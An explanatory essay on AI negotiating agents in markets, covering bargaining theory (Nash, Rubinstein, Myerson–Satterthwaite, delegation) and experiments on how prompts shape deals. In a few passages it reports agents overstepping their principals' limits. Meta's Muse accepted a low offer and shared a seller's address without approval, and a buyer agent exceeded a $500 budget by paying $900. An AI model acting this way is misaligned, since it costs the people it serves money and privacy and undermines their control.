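# How AI agents with different preferences bargain and trade in open markets

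## Agents, preferences and the gain from a trade

An AI agent in a market is software that makes offers, accepts deals or sets prices for someone. Some agents haggle in ordinary language over a used keyboard or a supply contract. Others only post prices and change them as sales come in. Economists have modelled bargaining since John Nash's work of 1950, and programmers were building automatic negotiators long before chatbots, but large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) have made it easy to hand over a whole negotiation. Sometimes both sides do this. Their agents then usually act for people who want different things and carry different instructions, and one may run on a much stronger model than the other. These differences affect both the total gain from the trade and how the two sides divide it.

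### One bicycle

A buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle, and its owner would sell it for anything above 60. If they trade at 80, the buyer pays 80 for something worth 100 to them, and the owner gets 80 for something worth 60 to them, so each is 20 better off. At 95, the owner gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. The gains add up to 40 either way, because the price only moves money from one to the other.

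The buyer and the owner are the principals, the people the agents act for. The buyer's 100 is a valuation, v, which is the most the bicycle is worth to the buyer. The owner's 60 is the seller's cost, c. Economists use that term even when, as here, it is only what the owner gives up by letting the bicycle go. At a price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c, which add up to the surplus, v − c. The seller's surplus share is (p − c)/(v − c), which at a price of 95 is 35/40, or 87.5%.

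A reservation price is the worst price at which a party still prefers the deal to no deal. Without an alternative deal, a buyer's reservation price equals its valuation and a seller's equals its cost. If a shop down the road sells an identical bicycle for 75, the buyer still values the bicycle at 100 but won't pay the owner more than 75. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the talks fail, and the shop raises this buyer's from 0 to 25.

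Each side normally keeps its limit, or reservation price, to itself. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) calls the range between the two reservation prices the zone of possible agreement. In the paper's bargaining game, neither party knows how wide that zone is or whether it exists. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, the right result is no deal, because at any price at least one side would lose money. An agent that never accepts such a loss satisfies what economists call individual rationality. Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models sometimes fail to meet even this basic requirement.

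Secrecy can also prevent good deals. If the owner guesses that the buyer would pay up to 120 and holds out for 110, there is no sale and the whole gain of 40 is lost. Such losses lower efficiency, which is the fraction of the largest possible total surplus that the agents realize. Efficiency also falls when the wrong people trade. If the owner sells the bicycle to someone who values it at 70 instead of to the buyer who values it at 100, the sale creates a surplus of 10 instead of 40, and efficiency is 25%.

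An agent that takes a larger share of the surplus in each deal can still earn less overall if it closes fewer deals. Suppose two selling agents each negotiate ten sales like this one, with a surplus of 40 per sale. The tough agent takes 80% of the surplus when it closes, but it closes only five sales and earns 5 × 32 = 160. The milder agent settles for half, closes all ten and earns 10 × 20 = 200. Anyone who looks only at completed deals will rank the tough agent first. Bergemann and colleagues measure average gains both over all negotiations and over closed deals alone.

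### How agents differ

"Different preferences" can mean several things, and they don't do the same work.

Trade can benefit both sides because people value the same thing differently. If the buyer and the owner both value the bicycle at 80, no price would make both of them better off. The more the buyer's valuation exceeds the owner's, the more gain there is to share, so people in a market have a lot to gain from trade when they want different things.

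Objectives are what the agent is trying to achieve, such as the highest profit, a quick sale, a fair split or a larger share of the market. An owner who moves house on Friday might tell an agent to sell fast, and the agent might accept 65, which gives the buyer 35 of the 40 gained from the trade. If an empty garage by Friday is worth another 15 to the owner, the owner hasn't really done badly, although the deal looks poor in money alone. But if nobody asked for speed and the model just tends to accept offers, the loss is real. An observer who sees only the price of 65 can't tell which of these happened.

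An agent's capability includes both its model and the data it can use. An agent with the prices of fifty recent sales can check that 85 is ordinary for such a bicycle, while one without them has to rely on the seller's word. After twenty messages of pressure, an agent may still keep to its limit or may have lost track of it. In *Project Deal*, an office market where Claude models traded belongings for employees of the AI company Anthropic, the stronger model got better terms.

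Agents' objectives and capability can't raise the gain from this one bicycle above 40, but they can change how it is divided, or waste it through failed talks or long delays. In practice these influences come together, since a firm that buys a negotiating agent gets a model, a supplier's training choices and a set of instructions in one package. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) separates them by independently varying the strength of the model, the company behind it and the wording of the prompt across 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The agents were built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The study also distinguishes the surplus the agents created from how they divided it, because the influences may not affect both in the same way.

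### The machinery, and the markets it works in

An LLM agent works from a plain-text prompt that states whom it acts for, what the good costs or is worth to that party, and what to aim for. It then writes messages and makes offers based on the prompt and the conversation so far. The prompts can be very short. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment on agents that negotiate with and without their user present, the seller's prompt gives a production cost of 40 for a widget, one unit to sell, and the advice that "higher sale profit is better". The buyer's prompt gives a valuation of 90 and the advice that a lower price is better "conditional on buying the item". The gain from a trade is therefore 50. The wording is slightly asymmetric, because a model could read the buyer's prompt as a nudge to buy, while the seller's prompt has no matching nudge to sell. When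 the user is present, the agent gets none of these figures and has to ask for guidance before it proposes or accepts anything.

In free conversation, it is unclear whether "I could maybe do 80" is an offer. Bergemann and colleagues therefore give their agents separate commands for sending a message, making a binding offer and answering one, so that a program can determine who agreed to what. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) give a sense of how much the prompt alone can vary. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, they invited people to write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, then ran the agents against one another more than 180,000 times.

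A learning algorithm for pricing does not need language. It posts a price, records the profit and updates its estimate of how good that price is. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, but occasionally tries another in case that one is now better. Its owner decides what counts as success, usually profit, and how quickly new results should outweigh old ones, but nobody writes its strategy.

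The distinction between the two kinds of agent is becoming less clear. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes LLM sellers trained by reinforcement learning. The model negotiates many times, a program scores each result, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. The finished agent still takes a prompt, but past rewards have shaped how it bargains.

These agents meet in several sorts of market. In one-to-one haggling, a buyer and a seller exchange offers until one accepts or walks away. Classified sites such as Craigslist connect many private buyers and sellers, who often still haggle over the sale. A shop posts prices that customers take or leave, so the customer's skill lies in searching and the shop's in setting prices. Auctions use rules known beforehand to choose a winner and a price from competing bids. Mixtures of these forms are common.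 In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, for example, the seller haggles with several buyers at once over private channels, which is part haggle and part auction.

### Agents already at work

Walmart, the usual example, has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring people to bargain with such small suppliers would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart used a chatbot. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, Walmart's average savings from the chatbot ranged from 7% to 10% as of 2023, and suppliers got earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance of more business in return. Staff set the acceptable trade-offs beforehand, and the chatbot worked within them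 and produced deterministic results, so it was not an LLM agent in today's sense.

Human control has loosened since. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, class Walmart's system as fully autonomous because it settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person still approves the final agreement. Pactum, which supplies Walmart's negotiation agent, says on its website that the bots have extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Longer terms let Walmart pay later, which costs a supplier money unless it gets a concession in exchange. Nearly all the published figures measure the buyer's savings. A 7% saving could be new surplus or a transfer from suppliers,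 and outsiders can't tell how much is each without knowing the suppliers' costs.

Alibaba's FishBargain answers buyers on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand site, for private sellers who lack the time or skill to haggle. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, say it aims to sell at the highest possible price and that thousands of sellers had tried it. One part of the program extracts the buyer's offer from the chat, another picks the next move, and a third writes the reply. In tests, the full system closed 69% of deals, against 55% for a plain baseline. The price was on average 15% of the way from the seller's floor to the list price, against 5% for the baseline. (The paper describes a higher figure as better for the buyer, but under its formula a higher figure is better for the seller.) If the bicycle had a floor of 60 and a list price of 100, a figure of 15% would mean a price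 of about 66. The measure leaves out the buyer's valuation, so it doesn't show how the two sides split the surplus.

An agent can also do something its principal doesn't want. In September 2026 a Facebook Marketplace user complained that Muse, an agent made by Meta, had accepted a low offer for a keyboard he had listed at 15 Canadian dollars and given the buyer his address, all without his approval. The buyer came, waited, and left a bad rating. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* is based on the user's account and screenshots, which don't explain why the agent acted this way.

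Market operators differ in how much access they give outside agents. In October 2026 Walmart announced a gateway that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini search its shop and buy at its posted prices; customers can set a spending limit or choose to approve each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents. Amazon blocks external agents entirely, and eBay forbids bots that place orders without human review, as The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) reports.

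### When an uneven split is systematic

Suppose the bicycle sells for 95, which gives the seller's agent 87.5% of the surplus. The seller's agent may have been the better agent, but an unequal split can have other causes.

One is the alternative each side has. If the buyer can again get the same bicycle from the shop for 75, the buyer can gain 25 without the owner, so a deal between the two adds only 15 to what they would have had anyway. If they split that 15 evenly, the price is 67.50, and the buyer gains 32.50 and the owner 7.50. Two equally skilled agents could therefore divide the total gain 81 to 19.

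The order of moves also matters. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a set of bargaining experiments with LLM agents, includes a variant with just two messages, in which the first agent names a price and the second accepts or rejects it. If the seller's agent moves first, it could ask 99, and a buyer's agent that cares only about money should accept, since a gain of 1 is better than no gain. If the buyer's agent moves first, the price could be 61. Bargaining theorists work out how much of this advantage remains when the second agent can make a counteroffer.

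Luck also affects the seller's share. If the price were equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, the seller's share would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. In 95% of ten-sale series, the average share would fall between roughly 32% and 68%. Over a thousand sales, that range narrows to about 48% to 52%. A ten-point gap is therefore strong evidence only in a large trial.

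An outcome is systematically uneven when a gap in gains recurs across many trades and follows an identifiable trait, such as the model, the role or the instructions. To show that, an experimenter has to hold the goods, valuations and alternatives fixed, change the trait, and see whether the gap changes with it. *Who Should Know What?* runs each pairing of a cost and a valuation twice, once with the seller moving first and once with the buyer, which removes the first-mover advantage from the average. But with only 30 negotiations, ten for each size of surplus, chance could still affect that average. Bergemann and colleagues had five models play both buyer and seller against every model, in 15,000 negotiations, so that no model could look strong just because it always had the easier role. In Liang and Xu's experiments, nobody has an alternative to the deal, each side opens in half of the main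 trials, and every combination of conditions runs 15 times per model.

Roles and seats still matter under controls of this kind. If sellers do worse whichever model they use, the gap is still systematic, but it follows the role. A platform that always let sellers speak first would give them the first seat's advantage permanently. Liang and Xu caution that the shares they report describe how the models behave under one common set of prompts, and that a gap between two models may narrow or reverse under others.

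## How a gain is divided in theory when bargainers differ

Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both the bicycle's owner and its buyer better off. For a long time, economists couldn't predict which price the two would settle on, and most attributed it to a vague "bargaining ability", according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). Game theorists have since linked the split to more specific factors, such as each side's alternatives, patience, information and ability to commit. Their models assume idealized players, and most predate LLMs by decades, but they provide a baseline for how uneven the split would be if both agents bargained perfectly.

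### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Write u₁ and u₂ for how much each of them values the outcome (their utilities), and q₁ and q₂ for what each gets without a deal. Nash's answer is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

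(u₁ − q₁) × (u₂ − q₂)

If neither side has an alternative and utility is measured in money, the product for the bicycle is (100 − p)(p − 60). A price of 80 gives the maximum, 20 × 20 = 400, while a price of 95 gives only 5 × 35 = 175.

Now suppose a shop sells the same bicycle for 70, so the buyer could gain 30 there. The product becomes (100 − p − 30)(p − 60), which peaks at a price of 65. The buyer gains 35 and the owner 5, a quarter of what the owner gained before.

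Nash derived the rule of multiplying the gains from four conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. No other possible deal should be better for both sides. If the two are in identical positions, they should gain equally. The units used to measure each person's utility shouldn't matter. And if the parties would choose some deal from a long list, they should still choose it when other deals are removed from the list.

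The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would have a larger product. All possible deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region bounded by the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in that region were available, the first and second conditions would require the one where each side gains 1. Removing the deals that aren't available doesn't change that choice.

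Nash's barter example shows that equal money gains are a special case. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill values the ball more than Jack does, and hands it over only because he has no better way to pay. If they had money and valued it equally, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would gain 9.

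Later theorists relaxed the assumption of equal skill by giving the two sides unequal weights. They raised one side's gain to the power w and the other's to the power 1 − w before multiplying the two. When utility is just money, each side's share of the surplus equals its weight, so an owner with a weight of 0.7 sells the bicycle for 88. Anyone who sees a price of 88 can work backwards to a weight of 0.7, but would still need to find out where the owner's advantage came from.

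Bargainers can differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose each extra unit of money matters less to the buyer than the one before, with the buyer's utility equal to the square root of the gain. The product of the two sides' utilities is then √(100 − p) × (p − 60), which peaks at a price of about 86.67, and the buyer's share of the surplus falls from a half to a third. This buyer cares more about getting some gain than about making it bigger, and so gives way more easily when the deal might collapse.

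In Nash's model, the more risk-averse of two bargainers gets worse terms against any given opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, trace this general theorem to work published around 1980 but argue that it is fragile. It holds if one bargainer is more averse to every risk, but they construct a bargainer who is more cautious about nearly all risks, except those that include a breakdown or something almost as bad, and who still gets better terms. A party's terms in Nash's model depend mainly on how much it fears the bad outcomes, so an agent's caution about paying 85 or 90 is a different matter from its anxiety about ending up with no bicycle.

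### Patience and the order of offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash left out. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They can alternate like this forever, but they have a reason to agree because delay makes the pie worth less to them. With a discount factor of 0.90, a gain of 10 that arrives one round later is worth only 9 now.

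The solution is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own plan. Rubinstein requires this at every point in the talks, which rules out empty threats. For example, an opponent will ignore a player's claim that an offer is final if the player would obviously keep bargaining after a refusal.

The player who proposes first has discount factor d1, and the other player has d2. The first player keeps a share x when proposing, and the second keeps a share y when proposing.

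- The first player offers just enough to stop the second from waiting for a turn to propose, so 1 − x = d2·y.
- The second player reasons in the same way when it is their turn, so 1 − y = d1·x.
- Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = d2(1 − d1·x), and therefore x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

For example, a patient owner might have a discount factor of 0.95 and a less patient buyer 0.90. If the owner proposes first, the owner gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%, of the gain, and the bicycle sells for 87.59. If the buyer proposes first, the buyer gets 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, which leaves the owner about 66%, and the bicycle sells for 86.21. In both cases they agree on the first offer.

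Moving first adds only about three percentage points to a bargainer's share of the surplus here. The right to make a counteroffer removes most of the advantage the first mover has when there is only a single offer. Patience matters much more. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.95, the owner would get only 51% of the surplus when moving first.

In the model, patience still affects the split when software exchanges offers in milliseconds, even though hardly anything is lost in one round. Faster offers remove only the advantage of going first. As the time between offers shrinks, the split approaches a ratio set by how fast each side's gain loses value over time, and in this example the patient owner gets about 67% whoever starts. Binmore and colleagues use this result to interpret the weights in Nash's product. If the parties agree to avoid delay, the more patient side has the larger weight.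 If they agree mainly because the talks might break off, the weights approach equality and the split approaches Nash's original solution.

Small changes to the setup can greatly change the split. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. If the owner loses 1 each round and the buyer loses 2, an owner who proposes first takes the entire surplus of 40. If the buyer proposes first, the buyer gets 1 and the owner gets 39. An agent's running costs look more like a fixed fee per message than a discount factor, so the fixed-cost model may fit some software better.

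Rounding can also remove the prediction altogether. Binmore and colleagues show that if two players with the same discount factor divide a dollar into whole cents, and that factor is above 0.99, any split can be an equilibrium. For the bicycle, with 40 whole-number steps between the two limits, the threshold would be 0.975. Fast agents that bargain in round numbers could easily have discount factors above that threshold, so even a price of 61 or 99 could be an equilibrium.

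The buyer's alternative also works differently in this model. A buyer who can leave at any time for a gain of 15 elsewhere gets nothing extra from it, because the owner knows that staying is worth about 20 to the buyer. If the shop offers a gain of 30, the buyer can credibly threaten to leave, and the owner has to match the shop's price of 70. Nash's product, with those gains as the disagreement point, gives prices of 72.50 and 65. Binmore and colleagues reconcile the two models by asking how the talks might end. An alternative that the buyer can choose to take only sets a minimum for the buyer's gain. If the talks may end by chance, for instance because somebody else may buy the bicycle overnight, the disagreement point in Nash's formula should be what each side would then be left with. An experimenter who tells an agent "you have another offer worth 30" should therefore specify which kind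 of alternative it is before calling a price of 70 a bad result.

### When each side hides its limit

So far both parties have known that the bicycle is worth 100 to one and 60 to the other. When they don't know, some good deals fail, and Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can fully prevent this. They assume the following:

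- A buyer and a seller trade one indivisible good for money. Each knows what it is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other.
- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and how much they value the good doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Either can stay out if they expect to lose by taking part.
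- Nobody else puts money in.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. This holds for haggling by chat as well as for sealed bids. A mediator could reproduce any equilibrium of any game by asking both sides for their true values and then making the moves they would have made. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator, who already does any useful bluffing for them. It is therefore enough to check the schemes in which neither side gains by lying.

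An owner with a cost of 20 can always act like one with a cost of 50 to seek a higher price. One remedy is for the buyer to pay the seller's stated cost and the seller to receive the buyer's stated valuation. Neither side can then improve its own price by lying, but the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and somebody has to cover the difference. If the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the smallest sufficient subsidy under Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula is about 16.7 per pair of traders, which equals the average gain that trade could create.

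The result depends on its assumptions. If everyone knows that the owner's cost is below 70 and the buyer's valuation is above 70, a posted price of 70 always produces efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Selling at 2 whenever both are willing is then efficient. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that wealth has no effect on how people value the good, and find cases where efficient trade is possible. That assumption is probably close enough to true for a used bicycle.

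*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple rule for which the size of the unavoidable loss can be calculated. Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. If the seller's cost c and the buyer's valuation v are still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, then in one equilibrium the seller asks 2c/3 + 25 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 8.33.

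The sellers' asks are spread evenly from 25 to about 92. If the buyer raises a bid b slightly, the buyer gains a few extra trades, each worth v − b. The higher bid also adds half the increase to the price of every trade the buyer would have made anyway, namely those with asks between 25 and b. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss, so v − b = (b − 25)/2. Solving for b gives the buyer's formula above.

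In the bicycle example, the owner with a cost of 60 asks 65, the buyer with a valuation of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 70. The owner gets only a quarter of the surplus, because a cost of 60 is fairly high in this market and a valuation of 100 is the highest possible. If the buyer's valuation were 80, the bid would be about 62, which is below the owner's ask of 65. They would not trade, and would miss a gain of 20.

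The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. This prevents about 44% of the trades that would have benefited both sides. The lost trades are those with the smallest gains, so the traders still realize about 84% of the total possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values are distributed this way, no rule does better on average without a subsidy.

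They also worked out that if the two can trade only through a broker who wants the largest profit, the broker allows a trade only when the gap is at least 50, half the range. Half of the possible gains are then lost, and the broker takes a cut of the rest. A marketplace that controls the channel between two agents might have a similar incentive.

People can get close to the sealed-bid equilibrium, at least with practice. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which people played 50 rounds of this game, and their bids and asks agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. An LLM agent that bargains over one bicycle and keeps no memory of the negotiation doesn't get that practice.

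### Giving an agent aims unlike one's own

A principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's own. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why, using the example of a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars but would like to pay 16,000. The seller has little reason to believe a buyer who merely says that 16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit 5,000 if the price goes above 16,000. Paying even slightly more would then cost the buyer over 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who can see the bet has to accept 16,000 or keep the house.

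Schelling describes two ways that hiring an agent can serve the same purpose. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see that they are. Or the principal can bring in an agent with its own interests. For instance, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

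Suppose the bicycle's owner uses an agent that bargains as though the owner's cost were 90. If the buyer believes it, maximizing Nash's product gives a price of 95, and the owner's real gain is 35 instead of 20. But if the buyer's agent also exaggerates, bargaining as though the bicycle were worth only 70, the two agents find no price and a gain of 40 is lost. Schelling warned of this danger and noted that the other side must see the commitment. The buyer can't see a floor of 95 hidden in a prompt, so it looks like any other high opening demand.

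Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often make binding commitments. Software might make this somewhat easier, since an owner could publish an agent's code or let a marketplace lock the agent's limits. But usually the person who wrote the agent's prompt can rewrite it, and the other side knows that.

The same logic applies to firms that compete for customers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first sets a manager's pay, which can depend on a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers see each other's terms and then choose how much to produce, a form of competition called a Cournot duopoly.

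Let the market price be 100 minus the total output of the two firms, and let each unit cost 40 to make. If a manager's target is a × profit + (1 − a) × revenue, that works out as revenue minus a × cost. A manager with a = 0.7 therefore behaves as if a unit cost only 28, and produces more. The rival's manager sees this, expects a lower price and cuts back. Fershtman and Judd's formulas give these results:

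| What the owners reward | Price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A also rewards sales | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both also reward sales | 52 | 288 | 288 |

Owner A gains by rewarding sales as long as B doesn't. B has the same incentive, and when both do it, each earns 28% less than if neither had. An owner who alone went back to rewarding only profit would earn even less, 256, because the rival's manager would keep pushing sales. Customers benefit because they get more goods at a lower price.

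If the managers set prices instead of quantities, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose the firms' products are similar but not identical, and each firm sells 100 − 5 × its own price + 4 × its rival's price, again at a unit cost of 40. Managers who simply maximize profit charge 50, and each firm earns 500. But a firm that charges more now leads its rival to charge more as well, so each owner wants a manager who is less keen on sales than a profit-maximizer. With the rewards the owners choose, the price rises to about 53.6 and each firm earns about 632, so both owners gain this time and customers pay more. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes competition fiercer when firms set quantities and softer when they set prices.

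A firm that picks the objective for its pricing agent is in much the same position as these owners. An instruction such as "protect the margin" could raise profits without any contact between the firms, provided the rival's agent notices and responds. The effect weakens as the number of firms grows. Fershtman and Judd prove that when firms compete in quantities, the rewards owners set approach plain profit as the number of firms goes to infinity.

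### Which assumptions LLM agents may break

In Nash's and Rubinstein's basic models, an uneven split is still efficient, because the parties agree at once and share the whole surplus, even when one of them gets 69% of it. Deals fail because of hidden information or conflicting commitments. A market of agents could therefore have lopsided prices without broken-off talks, or the reverse.

The bargaining models also predict that if two agents have the same payoffs, alternatives, patience and information, it shouldn't matter which language model runs them. Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled. If agents' shares differ by language model while everything else stays fixed, that is evidence that at least one agent isn't playing as the theory requires.

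LLM agents may not divide a gain as the theory predicts. Nash assumed that bargainers know exactly what they want and what the other side wants. An LLM agent has a few sentences of prompt, which may give a valuation but seldom a discount factor or an attitude to risk. Experimenters can write patience into the prompt and see whether the agent bargains accordingly, but nothing guarantees that it will calculate what that patience implies. Bergemann and colleagues also found that leading models sometimes accept loss-making deals, which conflicts with Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that traders stay out when they expect to lose.

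Weak reasoning can also help a bargainer. Schelling wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", and pointed out that a threat can't deter someone who doesn't understand it. An agent that doesn't understand that an offer is final and keeps asking for 75 may get 75 from an opponent that reasons well, or the two may fail to reach a deal.

Honesty is another departure, and a relevant one because developers often train models to be truthful. Two agents that submitted their true values under Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule would realize all of the possible gains, compared with 84% for two perfectly strategic agents. But suppose the buyer's agent always bids its true valuation, and the seller's agent knows this and picks the ask that is best for the seller. The owner of the bicycle then asks about 73 and sells it for about 87. Averaged over all values, the pair realizes 89% of the possible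 gains, more than two strategic agents would. The seller takes three quarters of that, and the honest buyer earns little more than half of what a strategic buyer would have.

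## How a person's wishes and instructions shape the deal

Unlike Nash's bargainers, people who hand a negotiation to an LLM agent seldom know exactly what they want. The bicycle's owner has a rough idea of a fair price, wants the garage empty soon and would rather not deal with rude strangers. The owner has to put these wishes into words, the model has to interpret the words, and the agent has to act on them while a buyer argues with it. Information can get lost at each step.

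### From a wish to an offer

Suppose the owner who values an empty garage by Friday at 15 tells the agent, "Sell my bike, don't go below 60, I'm moving on Friday." If nobody else is interested by Thursday night, a sale at 50 would leave the owner 5 better off, but an obedient agent will turn it down. The owner gave a limit that suits an ordinary sale and didn't adjust it for the deadline.

An interview can bring out things that people forget to write down. Before Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude interview employees about what they might sell or buy. Project Swap, another office market, also used interviews. But an interviewer learns only what it asks about, and few people could say what every delay or combination of goods is worth to them.

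When a person's instructions don't cover a situation, the model fills the gap. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra compare a prompt to what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that can't cover every situation that may come up. A principal who hires a person on vague terms can add a commission, which gives that person a reason to work out what the principal would want. A commission doesn't motivate a language model, and its aims in these situations come from its training, which the principal can't inspect. Imas and colleagues call the resulting risk "specification hazard".

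An agent can also break a clear instruction. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer's agent that had a budget of $500 and bought for $900.

### One car and many prompts

To measure how much of a person's wishes is lost on the way to a deal, a researcher has to know what the person wanted, so Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent that would buy a used car and another for an agent that would sell it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them created a surplus of $4,000. If the agents didn't agree, both scored zero.

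Participants had to write a "strategic playbook" that would work for a range of figures. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting.

Each writer's bonus in dollars was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000. If the selling agent got 20,500 for the car and the buying agent paid 19,500, each had won 2,500 and the writer earned 2.50 dollars. Even splits in both roles earned the writer 2 dollars. Nobody had a private reason to want the car or to sell it fast, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. The stakes were small, though, so some people may not have tried very hard, and this design can't distinguish low effort from low skill.

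If the agents had all pursued the goal equally well, their results would have differed only by chance, since a language model can produce a different negotiation each time, even from the same two prompts. Imas and colleagues matched each person's agents with various opponents, which let them separate the effect of the person who wrote the prompt from the effect of the opponent.

The results clustered at two points, no deal and an even split. Overall, they were at least as spread out as when people negotiated over the same car themselves, even though agents that share a model could make a market more uniform.

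The writers' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings of their prompts, which represent a text's meaning and style as lists of numbers, explained 63%. The agents had no information about their writers beyond the prompts, so personal characteristics could matter only through what people wrote. If the two figures are comparable, nearly three quarters of what the prompts explained had no link to any characteristic the researchers measured. Two people of the same age, gender and personality could still write prompts of very different quality.

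*Agentic Interactions* reports that gender and personality were among the characteristics that predicted results, and that the patterns were sometimes the reverse of those between human negotiators. One possible reason is that writing instructions takes different strengths from negotiating live. Someone who gives way under pressure can take their time to write "never accept the first offer" and leave the agent to hold out. This is a guess, and other explanations could fit equally well.

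Imas and colleagues define "machine fluency" as the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. People varied a lot in this ability, and their characteristics partly predicted it. A machine fluency score alone doesn't show whether a person knows little about bargaining or bargains well but can't explain the method to a model. Someone who knows little could copy a good negotiator's strategy, while someone who can't explain their method might do better with an agent that asks questions.

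Better models made little difference in this experiment, so a participant couldn't have made up for a weak prompt by choosing a stronger model. But Imas and colleagues used 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at filling in what a vague prompt leaves out.

### What worked in the MIT competition

The car experiment shows that wording matters a great deal, but Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition gives more detail on which wording to choose. It took place online in February 2025 and drew entrants from more than 40 countries. They practised on the sale of a used lamp, then each submitted an agent to a round-robin tournament. The agents negotiated with one another over the sale of a chair, a rental contract between landlord and tenant, and a job offer. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do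 best.

The organizers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, how efficiently the agent negotiated and what impression it left on the other agent. They then related these scores to the agent's warmth and dominance. A warm agent is friendly and shows that it understands what the other side needs, while a dominant agent pushes its own interests. Psychologists treat these qualities as separate, so an agent can be high on both or low on both.

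Warmer agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Thanks, questions and positive language in the transcripts were associated with more deals and better results. Dominant agents tended to have longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it ended up claiming little value. The tough agent that closed only five of its ten bicycle sales had the same problem. To match the total gains of rivals that take half of each surplus, an agent that takes 80% has to close at least 62.5% as many deals.

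The walkouts are odd in theory, because in Rubinstein's model a party that cares only about money accepts a small gain if holding out can't bring a larger one, however unpleasant the other side is. People often refuse such deals on principle, and models trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. If so, the ruthless agent failed because its author wrongly expected its opponents to care only about money. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

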